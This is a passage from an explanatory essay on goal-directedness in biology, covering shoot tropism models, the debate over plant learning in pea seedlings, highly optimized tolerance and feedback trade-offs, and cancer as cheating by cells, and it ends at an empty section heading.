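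Whether development was selected to resist disturbance affects what we can say about an embryo's goals. Selection has presumably favoured flies with properly placed segments, so on Mayr's view the gap genes' activity would still have a goal even if selection never favoured resistance to variation in Bicoid. The resistance would then be a real property of the embryo, but not one of its functions. Flint's definition does not depend on this history, because the borders converge either way.

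The yeast experiment shows another problem with inferring convergence from uniformity, which is that a population can be uniform because it has lost its unusual individuals as well as because development corrects itself. The natural strains looked alike partly because selection had removed strains that looked different, not because each would have reached the same shape whatever mutations it had. The fly embryos are better evidence of convergence because the differences between them shrink as they develop.

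## Plant growth toward light and whether it needs intelligence

A plant keeps correcting its shape for as long as it lives, whereas a fly embryo has less than two hours to correct its pattern of gene activity. A seedling on a windowsill bends toward the glass, and if someone turns the pot around, it bends back the other way. Some biologists call this behaviour intelligent, while others think simple responses in each part of the stem are enough to explain it.

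Charles Darwin and his son Francis studied this bending, which botanists call phototropism, in *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880). They put opaque caps on the tips of oat and canary-grass seedlings and lit them from one side. Seedlings with bare tips bent toward the light, while those with capped tips stayed nearly straight. The Darwins concluded that the tip detects light and sends some influence down to the part that bends. (Francis later accepted that the lower part is sensitive too, though much less so.)

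When light comes from one side, the near side of a shoot receives more of it than the far side. Proteins called phototropins absorb blue light and respond to this difference, and the plant then moves more of the hormone auxin to the shaded side. Auxin makes shoot cells lengthen, so the shaded side grows faster and the shoot bends toward the light. In a shoot 2 millimetres wide, half a millimetre of extra growth on the shaded side turns the tip by about 14 degrees. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2015), in *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants*, note that not every plant senses light mainly at the tip. In thale cress seedlings, the whole growing part of the stem senses it.

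Shoots also grow upward in the dark. Heavy starch grains in some of their cells settle to the bottom of the cell, and auxin then makes the lower side of the shoot grow faster. In *Inclination not force is sensed by plants during shoot gravitropism*, Chauvet, Pouliquen and colleagues used a centrifuge to vary the strength of gravity for four species. The response depended on the angle of tilt but not on the strength of the force.

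### How a cut tree grows back

The growing tip of a shoot makes auxin, which flows down the stem and helps keep the buds below it dormant. If someone cuts off the tip, the supply of auxin falls and the buds can use sugar that the tip would have taken, so some of them start to grow. Putting auxin on the cut end usually keeps the buds dormant.

Several buds may start to grow on a stump at once, so the new tree often has several trunks. On each new shoot, auxin from the tip again suppresses the buds below. The tree in Flint's box could therefore regrow a crown without any of its cells containing a plan for one.

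New shoots often lean, and a storm can tilt an old trunk. A woody stem can't straighten in the way a seedling does, because finished wood no longer lengthens. Caulus, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioception drives tension wood formation for autotropic straightening and postural control*, explain that many broadleaved trees instead add tension wood on one side. Its fibres have a thick inner layer, mostly of cellulose, that develops a strong pull. Tension wood on the upper side of a leaning stem pulls the stem upright. (Conifers use a different kind of wood, which pushes from below.)

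### Why a shoot has to sense its own bend

Bastien, Bohr and colleagues (2013), in *Unifying model of shoot gravitropism reveals proprioception as a central feature*, proposed that each part of a shoot responds both to its tilt and to how bent it is:

dC/dt = −bA − gC

A is the tilt from vertical at a point on the shoot, C is the curvature there (the change in tilt per centimetre along the shoot), and b and g are the shoot's sensitivities to tilt and curvature. The first term bends a leaning part toward the vertical, and the second straightens a bent part, whichever way it bends. Biologists call an organism's sensing of its own shape proprioception, and they know little about how plants do it.

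Suppose a straight shoot leans at 50 degrees, with its base clamped at that angle. If the shoot senses only tilt, every part starts to bend upward at the same rate. The tip turns fastest, because the bending of everything below it adds up. It soon points straight up, but the lower parts still lean, so they keep bending and carry it past the vertical. The tip starts to bend back only once it leans the other way.

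Bastien, Moulia and colleagues (2012), in *Analytical Solution of the Proprio-Graviceptive equation for shoot gravitropism of plants*, solved the equation exactly, both with and without the curvature term. If b is 0.02 per centimetre per hour and g is either zero or 0.1 per hour, their solutions give these tilts at the tip, where a minus sign means that it has gone past the vertical:

| Hours | Shoot senses tilt only | Shoot senses tilt and curvature |
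|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50° | 50° |
| 5 | −10° | 1° |
| 10 | −20° | −5° |
| 20 | 2° | 0° |
| 30 | 15° | 1° |
| 60 | −12° | 1° |

The shoot that senses only tilt never settles into a steady shape. Its clamped base always leans at 50 degrees, so the bend there tightens by another degree per centimetre every hour. The other shoot overshoots slightly, but as it bends, the straightening term grows until it balances the first term. The tilt at a distance s from the base is then

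A = A₀e^(−bs/g)

where A₀ is the tilt at the base. In the example, the final tilt is 50 degrees at the base, 18 degrees at 5 centimetres, 7 degrees at 10 centimetres and 1 degree at the tip. Most of the bend ends up near the base, as it does in real shoots.

The final shape depends on the ratio B = bL/g, where L is the length of the part that can bend. B is 4 in the example. If it were 1, the tip would stop at 18 degrees, well short of the vertical. With a higher B, the tip ends up closer to the vertical but is more likely to overshoot on the way.

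### How well the model fits

Bastien and colleagues tested the model on 11 species of flowering plants, and other researchers later extended it to trees. *A unifying modeling of plant shoot gravitropism* (Bastien, Douady and Moulia, 2014) reports that the model holds across a hundredfold range of organ sizes. Bastien and colleagues say it can explain most of the variety they observed once they have estimated B for each plant. However, *Coupled ultradian growth and curvature oscillations during gravitropic movement* (Bastien, Guayasamin and colleagues, 2018) notes that wheat seedlings control their posture more tightly than the model predicts. *A quantitative model for spatio-temporal dynamics of root gravitropism* concludes that roots need curvature sensing too.

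A good fit does not prove that plants sense curvature, because a bent stem might straighten passively, like a bent ruler when released. Caulus and colleagues tested this possibility by laying young poplars on their sides in spherical chambers lit equally from all directions, so light gave no cue to which way was up. After 10 to 12 days, when the stems had partly bent upward, the researchers began slowly rotating seven of the trees around a horizontal axis. This stopped the trees from sensing a constant direction of gravity, so b was effectively zero and the model predicted that the stems would straighten.

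The stems kept bending for a few days, then gradually became almost straight. They formed tension wood on the upper side while bending upward, then on the lower side, the outside of the bend, while straightening. Springback needs no new wood, so the tension wood on the lower side is strong evidence that the trees straightened actively. It also contradicts the textbook rule that tension wood forms only on the upper side of a leaning stem.

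### Adding light

If light comes from an angle P to the vertical, and the shoot's sensitivity to light is n, Bastien and colleagues predict that the tip will settle at

A = P/(1 + M), where M = b/n

For example, if the light is horizontal and the shoot is twice as sensitive to gravity as to light, the tip settles at 90/3, or 30 degrees from vertical. The two responses add up, so the shoot needs no separate step to choose between the directions.

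They checked this against earlier measurements of oat seedlings at various tilts and light levels. For tilts up to 90 degrees, the results fell on a single curve, with M roughly proportional to brightness to the power of −0.4. Light ten times as bright would therefore reduce M from 2 to 0.8 and turn the tip in the example from 30 degrees to 50. The curve failed for larger tilts, where the model's approximations are poor. These measurements give only the final angle of the tip, so they test less of the model than the poplar experiment did. Twelve wheat seedlings that Bastien and colleagues filmed bent in the predicted order, first along their whole length and then mostly near the base. But after about ten hours, the first leaf broke through the sheath they were studying.

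### Is this intelligence?

The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas defines intelligence as behaviour that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Trewavas (2026) gives the example of a knotweed that grows far more root in dry soil and larger leaves in shade. Another argument is that a plant can reach the same goal, a flowering individual, from a seed, a cutting, a damaged embryo or a single cell. This equifinality is good evidence that plants are optimizing systems in Flint's sense.

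Trewavas writes that "life itself is intelligent". By this definition, plants qualify simply because, like all organisms, they adapt in order to survive. Growth toward light is much weaker evidence of intelligence in any narrower sense. Meeting the definition doesn't show whether a plant does anything that a few local responses would not produce.

In 2006 some researchers proposed a field called plant neurobiology, arguing that electrical signals and hormone transport in plants resemble signalling between nerve cells. The next year, 36 plant scientists signed a letter against it (Henry, *Can Plants Learn to Associate Stimuli with Reward?*). Pecere (2026) writes in *Plant cognition after Darwin* that many scientists reject claims of plant intelligence because plants lack neural systems and the evidence is insufficient.

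Plants' lack of neurons is a reasonable objection to claims that they are conscious, because the clearest cases of consciousness all involve brains. It does not settle whether plants can learn, since Ashby's homeostat also had no neurons, yet it searched for connections that worked and kept them. The objection also does not apply to Trewavas's definition of intelligence, which mentions only behaviour.

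*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (Rosciglione, 2026) takes a position between the two. Rosciglione rejects plant intelligence in the strong sense, which involves conscious thought or representation, but would call a plant's behaviour cognitive if the plant combined signals, selected flexibly among responses, used information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjusted as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus-response account cannot describe.

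Rosciglione also denies that phototropism is merely automatic, because plants combine several signals and respond according to context. But the extended growth model sums the effects of light and gravity, and the same equation predicts different responses in different contexts. Phototropism alone therefore does not seem to meet the stricter conditions. Learning would be better evidence, because the growth model cannot give a stimulus a new meaning.

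### Can peas learn?

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported that pea seedlings can learn as Pavlov's dogs did. They grew each seedling in a dark tube that forked into two arms. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew from one arm for 90 minutes, and an hour after it started, a blue light came on for an hour. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always in the opposite arm for others. The light moved between the left and right arms, so only the fan predicted where the light would appear.

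On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, some received only the fan, which the experimenters placed so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the last light. A seedling that had learned should grow away from the last light. Of the 26 seedlings tested this way, 17 did. All 19 controls, which had neither fan nor light that day, grew toward the last light.

In a second experiment, 11 of 18 seedlings followed the fan cue when training took place during their usual daytime. Only 47 percent did when training fell partly outside that time, and 20 percent when it fell wholly outside. In those two conditions, the controls no longer reliably followed the last light either.

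Learning could explain the large difference between tested seedlings and controls, but the fan may instead have disturbed the seedlings' response to the last light, so that they grew at random. Across the two daytime experiments, 28 of 44 seedlings grew as predicted, and random growth would produce a split at least that uneven about 10 percent of the time. In an earlier test with a light in each arm, a fan neither attracted nor repelled seedlings, but that test did not show whether a fan could disrupt their growth toward a single earlier light.

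Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more seedlings, and an observer who did not know their treatments scored them. The table gives the number of seedlings counted with and without the fan on the test day. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fan had no effect.

| Fan and light in training | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
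|---|---|---|
| Same arm | 13 and 10, p = 0.0027 | 61 and 60, p = 0.335 |
| Opposite arms | 13 and 9, p = 0.0017 | 42 and 40, p = 0.387 |

Markel found no significant effect of the fan in either group. About 40 percent of the seedlings were not counted because they grew too fast or too slowly. Markel also used a different variety of pea because the original was not available.

The most important difference was that Markel's control seedlings grew only slightly more often toward where light had last appeared, whereas all of Gagliano and colleagues' daytime controls did. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) argued that light must reliably attract seedlings before they can learn to associate a fan with it. They suspected that Markel had placed the mazes too close together, so that stray light reached the plants.

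In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) replied that the lamp inside each maze supplied most of the light. Markel argued that the original result was the one that needed explaining, because seedlings had followed a single hour of light perfectly after earlier light from the other side. Thale cress has barely begun to bend after an hour. But Markel conceded to the reviewers of *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* that the study should have included a light that stayed in one arm, which would have helped explain the weak response.

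Gagliano and colleagues are right that Markel's experiment was a poor test of learning, but this does not strengthen the original evidence, which nobody has yet reproduced. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists Markel's attempt as the only one, but the philosopher Paco Calvo, who argues that plants are intelligent, has also tried. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* reports that Calvo and colleagues identified 11 problems that such attempts must solve, from germinating the seeds to designing the apparatus. Older studies of associative learning in plants give little reason for confidence, since according to *Debunking a myth* their results were mixed and nobody had replicated the positive ones.

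Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025) more recently reported a positive result in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*. They exposed plants to ultrasound and drought together, then to one of them alone 5 or 10 days later. They measured the activity of four genes and concluded that, for three of the genes, one stimulus had come to predict the other. Each sample included only three plants. No group received both stimuli at separate times before the test, so the first treatment may have changed how the plants responded to any later stress without teaching them to associate the two stimuli.

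Such after-effects are common in plants. Chauvet-Thiry, Moulia and colleagues report in *Revealing the hierarchy of processes and time-scales that control the tropic response* that even the response to gravity involves a form of memory. Evidence of memory is therefore not enough to show that a plant learns by association.

### An experiment that could show more than growth

The dispute depends largely on what intelligence requires. If flexible convergence is enough, a shoot that rights itself from many angles is already intelligent, and the growth model explains how that intelligence works. If learning is necessary, the pea experiment is the right kind of test but needs a better design. Intelligence may instead require a represented goal, as Levin claims for animal tissues. The growth model needs no such representation, because each part of the shoot responds only to its own tilt and bend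 and to the light.

A better pea experiment would give two groups the same test after different training. During training, the fan would always predict light in its own arm for one group and in the opposite arm for the other. On the test day, the fan would be in the same position relative to the last light for both groups. The growth model predicts that equal shares of each group will grow toward the fan, even if the fan attracts seedlings, repels them or makes them grow at random. If the seedlings have learned, the first group should grow toward the fan more often than the second.

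If the true shares were 65 and 35 percent, researchers would need to count about 42 seedlings per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With losses like Markel's, they would have to start with about 70 per group. They would also have to confirm beforehand that an hour of light reliably makes untrained seedlings turn, and film the plants to see when they start to bend.

A positive result would show that peas can learn, but not that they represent light as a goal. Psychologists test for this in rats by making a food unappealing after training and checking whether the rats still work for it. Researchers could similarly expose trained peas to light strong enough to harm them, then turn on the fan alone. Peas that had merely acquired a new response to the fan should still grow toward the arm where it had predicted light. If the trained peas stopped doing so but otherwise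 grew normally, that would be some evidence that the fan had come to stand for the light itself.

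## Why robust organisms are fragile to some disturbances

A shoot that responds strongly to tilt ends up closer to vertical, but it is also more likely to overshoot. The physicist Jean Carlson, the control theorist John Doyle and the physician Marie Csete have argued that such trade-offs are general. In their view, when design or natural selection tunes a system to withstand common disturbances, the system becomes sensitive to rare or unplanned ones. For example, an animal may survive large changes in weather and food but die from a mutation in a single gene. Carlson and Doyle called this pattern "highly optimized tolerance" in 1999.

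### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, explain the idea with a model of a forest. Each square of a grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square. If that square holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees after one spark.

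If a forester plants trees at random on a large grid, the yield at first rises with the number of trees. But once trees fill about 59 percent of the grid, many of them form one connected cluster that a single spark can destroy, so planting more lowers the yield.

A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle simulated this on a 32-by-32 grid where sparks were more likely in some squares than others. Their program started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, each where it would increase the expected yield most. It left lines of empty squares as firebreaks, mostly where sparks were common, and achieved a yield above 0.9.

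*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) calculates the best area for each patch of trees between firebreaks. This area is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the chance of a spark per unit of area, so patches should be a quarter of the area where sparks are eight times as likely.

Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees, half on the left and half on the right, and sparks land on the left eight times as often. The best design might have patches of 25 trees on the left and patches of 100 on the right. With the same total length of firebreak, the forester could instead make every patch about 44 trees. The table gives the average number of trees lost per spark.

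| | Sparks mostly on the left | Sparks mostly on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of 25 and 100 | 33 | 92 |
| Equal patches | 44 | 44 |

The specialized forest loses fewer trees than the forest with equal patches as long as the sparks keep to their usual pattern. If the pattern reverses, it loses more than twice as many. It is also sensitive to flaws. One stray tree in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next patch, while one more tree in a random forest makes almost no difference.

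The best design also makes losses heavy-tailed: very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve. The design puts large patches where sparks are rare, so large fires are rare but do happen. Newman and colleagues calculated that if we count only fires above a certain size, quadrupling that size should reduce the count to one eighth. In records of real forest fires, the count falls only to about half. Carlson and Doyle did not intend the model to describe forests realistically, so this mismatch matters less than whether organisms face the same trade-off.

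### Hares and tortoises

No one designs organisms, but Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) showed in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* that mutation and selection can produce designs similar to a forester's. They simulated a population of 1,000 small forests. Each forest had two offspring per generation, and a mutation occasionally added or removed a tree. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died, and those with the highest yields survived.

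For half of the starting population, the "hares", the yield in each generation depended on a single spark. For the other half, the "tortoises", it was an average over every possible spark. Both evolved firebreaks, but the hares lost theirs in the low-risk corner, where trees were usually more useful. The hares therefore won most of the time. When a spark finally hit that corner, nearly all of them died and the tortoises spread, until the hares overtook them again. (The simulation always preserved the best 50 of each type, so neither could die out.)

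A real organism's fitness depends on the disturbances it faces, not on an average over possible ones. However, Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the tortoises with forests that faced single sparks but mutated slowly. The assumption that the pattern of sparks stays the same is more important. *Degeneracy* (2009), a paper on robustness and complexity in biology, notes that the theory requires an environment that does not change too quickly. If the places where sparks usually land changed often, selection would favour firebreaks everywhere.

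### The waterbed effect

The forest's fragility comes from a shortage of space for firebreaks. Control theory gives a stronger result, which applies to every possible regulator under certain conditions. A regulator's sensitivity, S, is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. Feedback halves the effect if S is 0.5 and doubles it if S is 2. S usually depends on the disturbance's frequency, or how quickly it rises and falls.

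Suppose a regulator's correction equals half of the error from one step earlier. Under a constant disturbance of 10 units, the error settles at about 6.7, because 10 − 0.5 × 6.7 is about 6.7. But if the disturbance alternates between +10 and −10, each correction arrives as the disturbance changes sign, so it adds to the disturbance, and the error swings between +20 and −20. The table gives S for this regulator and for one that corrects 90 percent of the previous error.

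| Disturbance | S when correcting 50% | S when correcting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Repeats every four steps | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Repeats every three steps | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Repeats every two steps | 2 | 10 |

The stronger regulator resists slow disturbances better, but it multiplies the fastest one by ten. The natural logarithm of S, ln S, is negative when feedback reduces a disturbance and positive when feedback amplifies it. For both regulators, ln S averages exactly zero over all frequencies.

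The American engineer Hendrik Bode published a law of this kind for continuous systems in the 1940s. If ω is frequency, then

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing S down at some frequencies raises it at others. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the constraint to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

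The law assumes that the system is linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and that it is stable with and without feedback. It also assumes that the response around the feedback loop weakens at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². If the response weakens only as 1/ω, the integral is negative (Chen, *Principles of feedback design*). For example, if the drain of Bertalanffy's vessel opened wider the instant the level rose, feedback would reduce disturbances at every frequency. Most real regulators cannot do this because they have delays or several slow steps. A system that would be unstable without feedback faces a stricter limit than Bode's.

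The harm also depends on how wide a range of frequencies the amplification can spread across. If feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size across a band of frequencies one unit wide, spreading the amplification evenly over ten units makes disturbances there only 1.26 times as large. Confining it to one unit makes them ten times as large.

### Oscillations in yeast

Cells have this problem when they break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. In yeast, the levels of substances in this pathway, called glycolysis, can rise and fall about every 36 seconds. Biologists have studied these oscillations since the 1960s without agreeing on what they are for. In *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (2011), Chandra, Buzi and Doyle argue that they are a side effect of regulation and have no purpose.

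Glycolysis uses two molecules of ATP in its early steps and makes four in its later ones. ATP inhibits an early enzyme, so a shortage of ATP speeds the pathway up. But the extra early reactions use ATP before the later ones replace it, which makes the shortage worse at first.

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, h is the strength of this inhibition. When demand for ATP rises by a small amount d, the level of ATP eventually falls by

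d/(h − 1)

Stronger inhibition therefore keeps ATP steadier. But the level settles only if

0 < h − 1 < k + 2g

Here k is the rate of the later reactions, which depends on how much enzyme the cell makes, and g is how strongly ATP also inhibits a later enzyme. Suppose k is 3 and g is 0. If demand rises by 1 percent, ATP falls by 1 percent when h is 2 and by half a percent when h is 3. When h is 4, the fall would be only a third of a percent, but ATP starts to oscillate instead of settling. Raising g to 1 would stop the oscillation but would require a more complex enzyme. The cell could also raise k by making more enzyme, which takes energy and materials.

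Chandra and colleagues also derived a stricter version of Bode's law for such pathways. It applies to any linear regulator of the early enzyme, however complicated. Because the pathway uses ATP before making it, the regulator can't spread the amplification over high frequencies. When g is 0, S must reach at least 1.55 at some frequency if k is 3, and at least 2.41 if k is 1.

The model therefore predicts that cells with less of the later enzymes will oscillate more easily. To test this, Chandra and colleagues grew yeast in ethanol, which lowers the amounts of these enzymes, starved it briefly, and then gave it glucose without oxygen. In some cells, the level of NADH, another molecule in the pathway, fluctuated before it settled. This did not happen in cells grown in glucose. No cell kept oscillating under any of the conditions they tried.

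This is reasonable evidence that a shortage of enzyme makes glycolysis less stable. It is weaker evidence that the model's limit is the cause, because other models in which a shortage destabilizes the pathway would predict the same result.

The oscillations may also be useful. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* cites work suggesting that they help cells keep ATP high relative to ADP, its spent form. *Glucose Oscillations Can Activate an Endogenous Oscillator in Pancreatic Islets* describes a model of the pancreas's insulin-producing cells in which the oscillations drive bursts of electrical activity and changes in calcium. Chandra and colleagues' explanation could still be right about yeast, since other cells may have come to use an oscillation that began as a side effect.

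### Immunity tuned to past infections

After an infection, the immune system keeps memory cells that recognize the same microbe and similar ones. Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and fragility in immunosenescence*, modelled how these cells accumulate over a lifetime. At first, the simulated body's expected losses from infection fall because its memory cells match the microbes it usually meets. But it also becomes more vulnerable to new microbes, and eventually its expected losses rise.

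In this model, immunity declines with age even though no individual cell works less well. Older people do tend to respond less well to unfamiliar infections, but this is not good evidence that specialization is the cause, because ageing also shrinks the thymus, where new immune cells mature.

### How much fragility is avoidable?

Newman and colleagues objected to maximizing the average yield, because a sensible forester would be averse to risk and would give up a little timber to avoid disastrous fires. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the design with the highest average yield reached 0.904. Two designs chosen by giving more and more weight to large losses yielded 0.900 and 0.888, and very large fires were much rarer in both.

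Newman and colleagues only conjectured that such designs would also cope better if the sparks moved. The 1,000-tree forest gives some support. If the patches have 30 and 73 trees instead of 25 and 100, the average loss rises only from 33 to 35 trees under the usual sparks, and it falls from 92 to 68 under the reversed pattern. Much of the fragility therefore comes from the last small gain in performance. Carlson and Doyle had made a similar point, that engineers often accept less than the peak yield to protect against flaws.

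In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) tested how a simulated forest copes when lightning starts striking in different places. They divided the forest among several owners, each of whom tried to save only their own trees. With 64 owners, for example, the total yield usually stayed close to the best possible, and the forest coped much better with the change in lightning than an undivided forest did. The owners had built firebreaks around their own plots even where lightning was rare, so the firebreaks were spread more evenly.

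Some fragility comes from a species' lack of past exposure to a disturbance rather than from a trade-off. The American chestnut sprouts readily after felling, but a fungus from Asia killed billions of these trees in the twentieth century. The species had little resistance because it had never been exposed to the fungus. This does not show that the ability to resprout made it more vulnerable. In a trade-off, one kind of protection uses something that another kind needs, as when heat leaves a cell with less Hsp90 for its normal tasks.

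### What would count as evidence?

Heavy-tailed losses are poor evidence of highly optimized tolerance because other processes also produce them. In another forest model, trees sprout at random and lightning burns them. Without any design, the forest settles at a density where fires of all sizes occur. Physicists call this self-organized criticality. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle's heavy tail follows from other power laws that they assumed. In their forest model, however, one of those power laws comes from geometry, since a patch with four times the area needs a firebreak twice as long.

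Carlson and Doyle had already addressed part of this criticism by calling heavy tails the least important feature of their theory. A better test is to change where the sparks land, which makes little difference to a randomly grown forest but greatly increases losses in a specialized one.

*A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) looked for a similar contrast by varying the parameters of three models of cell division. It identified fragile mechanisms, including some targeted by drugs in cancer trials. This fits the theory, but most complicated systems have some parts that matter more than others. It would be better evidence if populations that had evolved to resist a common stress did worse than their ancestors under a rare one.

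Bode's law is more secure because it is a theorem, but it covers less. It applies to disturbances from outside, not to the loss of a gene or an organ, and it assumes linearity, which in cells is at best an approximation for small changes. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (Siami, Motee and colleagues, 2017) proves that a nonlinear version of the glycolysis model also has a limit that no regulator of the early enzyme can beat. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to damage inside a system. It finds that large linear networks can't both respond very efficiently and tolerate changes in the strength of their connections.

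Organisms can partly escape Bode's limit by using advance information. Chandra and colleagues mention sight, hearing and daily rhythms, which let an animal respond before a disturbance arrives. However, a wrong prediction causes its own errors.

### Robust to which disturbances?

Flint defines robustness as the variety and size of the perturbations a system can absorb. We can't always rank two systems by this measure, because each may absorb a perturbation that the other can't. To give each system a single score, we have to decide how much each perturbation counts.

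In the 1,000-tree example, the specialized forest has the lower average loss only if the usual pattern of sparks holds more than about 81 percent of the time. Below that, equal patches lose less on average. How often the pattern holds depends on the weather, not on either forest. A robustness score is therefore misleading unless it is reported with the disturbances it covers and how often each occurs. *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks*, a 2026 editorial, describes a study that specified the disturbances, measuring the power wind farms lost under uncertain winds and under attacks on the communication nodes among the farms. Similarly, we would have to report a tree's recovery from felling, drought and each disease separately, because a species that survives one may die from another.

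## Cancer and conflict between the goals of cells and organisms

Unlike felling or drought, a cancer develops from an organism's own cells. A tumour grows, attracts a blood supply, and often returns after surgery or drugs have removed most of it. If convergence is the only criterion, a tumour might also be an optimizing system, inside a body that normally limits such growth. The body would then contain processes with conflicting goals, and we would have to decide whether goals belong to the cells, the tumour or the whole organism.

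### How cells cheat

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, identify five kinds of cooperation that a complex body needs from its cells. Cancer cells break down each of them:

| Cells in a healthy body | Cancer cells |
|---|---|
| Limit how often they divide | Keep dividing |
| Die when they are damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| Specialize in different tasks | Lose their specialization and form disorganized masses |
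| Share oxygen and nutrients | Attract extra blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Maintain the material around them | Break it down and invade neighbouring tissue |

Aktipis and colleagues call this cheating, which they define as a breakdown of shared rules that gives a cell an advantage. A cell whose brake on division fails by chance is a cheater as long as it benefits from the failure, so the term does not imply that the cell has a strategy.

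In *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (2025), Maley, Boddy and colleagues add a sixth kind of cooperation, staying together, which cancer cells stop doing when they spread. They count at least ten separate origins of complex multicellular life and report cancer or something like it in every lineage, partly because their definition is broad. An abnormal growth on a plant or a seaweed can count even if it never invades other tissue.

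### Selection among cells and among organisms

Suppose a tissue contains a million cells. In each round of division, a normal cell leaves one descendant on average, while a mutant cell leaves 1.1. The normal cell's average is one because one of its two daughters dies or stops dividing. A single mutant then has about 14,000 descendants after 100 rounds, and its descendants outnumber the normal cells after about 145 rounds.

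In a hypothetical population, two kinds of animal start out equally common and breed true. The first kind controls cell division strictly, so only 10 percent of its members develop such a clone before they breed, compared with half of the second kind. Animals with the clone leave one offspring on average and those without it leave three, so the first kind averages 2.8 offspring and the second averages 2. After ten generations, the first kind makes up about 97 percent of the population.

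Selection among cells favours the mutant, but its success normally ends when the animal dies, because its descendants do not become eggs or sperm. Selection among animals favours the controls that stop the mutant, and these pass to the next generation and can improve over time. But if the clone appeared only after breeding, both kinds of animal would leave three offspring, so selection would not favour the stricter controls.

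Larger animals have more cells that could mutate, so selection should favour stronger controls on cancer in them. This may be why whales and elephants get less cancer than we would expect from their number of cells, as Aktipis and colleagues note.

A few cancers outlive the animal they came from. In one cancer of dogs, tumour cells have passed from dog to dog during mating for thousands of years. A blood cancer of soft-shell clams spreads in a similar way and can affect up to 95 percent of some populations. Natural selection can shape such a cancer over many hosts, as it shapes a parasite. On Mayr's view, there is therefore a stronger case for attributing goals to a contagious cancer than to an ordinary tumour, which evolves only during one patient's illness.

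Cancer cells may also come to cooperate with one another. Maley and colleagues point out that tumour cells breaking away in clusters are associated with a greater ability to spread. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that colonies of cancer cells compete, and that selection may favour colonies whose cells produce growth factors or attract blood vessels. If so, selection acts on groups of cells within the body as well as on single cells and whole animals.

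### Mutations in healthy tissue

Many researchers think that mutations turn cells into cheaters. *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* (Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) argues that DNA sequencing has undermined this view. Healthy tissue contains many mutations, including some that researchers believe drive cancer. Such mutations are also common in Barrett's oesophagus, an abnormal lining of the gullet, yet only about 1 percent of cases become cancer. About 20 percent of cases become cancer when abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts of the breast. When cancer does develop from these conditions, it often comes from a different clone.

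These findings show that a cancer-related mutation is often not enough to cause cancer. They do not refute the usual mutation theory, according to which most cancers need several mutations. Tumours without consistent driver mutations, such as some brain tumours, are a more serious problem for the theory, although different patients' tumours could have different genetic causes. Mutations clearly matter in some cases. Huang and colleagues accept that a single mutation in imatinib's target protein can make leukaemia cells resistant to the drug.

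Soto and Sonnenschein think that cancer is a fault in how a tissue is organized. In their view, cells divide unless something restrains them, so a cancer cell can multiply without gaining any new ability once its tissue stops restraining it. This theory predicts that the same cell can behave normally or abnormally depending on its surroundings.

### Tumour cells in mouse embryos

Experiments on teratocarcinomas support part of that prediction. These tumours usually develop from the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and contain a jumble of tissues along with stem cells that keep dividing. Normal mouse embryos can also form these tumours if experimenters transplant them to an abnormal site, so the wrong surroundings can lead normal cells to become cancerous.

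In the 1970s several groups tried the reverse, including Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee in 1975. They injected stem cells from teratocarcinomas into early mouse embryos and used genetic markers to trace the cells' descendants. Some of the descendants became part of the mice's normal tissues. (Illmensee later faced fraud allegations over claims to have cloned mice, according to *Tinkering with genes and embryos*, but other groups also produced mice with normal tissue from tumour cells.)

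Papaioannou (1993), in *Ontogeny, pathology, oncology*, reviews these experiments, including some of her own, and describes their limits. In most of the animals, the tumour cells contributed only small, scattered patches of tissue, and many of the animals developed tumours. Stem cells taken directly from embryos contributed much more tissue and rarely caused tumours. If the surroundings alone determined how a cell behaved, the two kinds of stem cell should have done equally well, so something in the tumour cells must have remained abnormal.

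Teratocarcinomas are also an unusually favourable case, because their stem cells resemble those of an early embryo. A lung or bowel tumour might respond much less to the same surroundings.

### Voltage in distant cells

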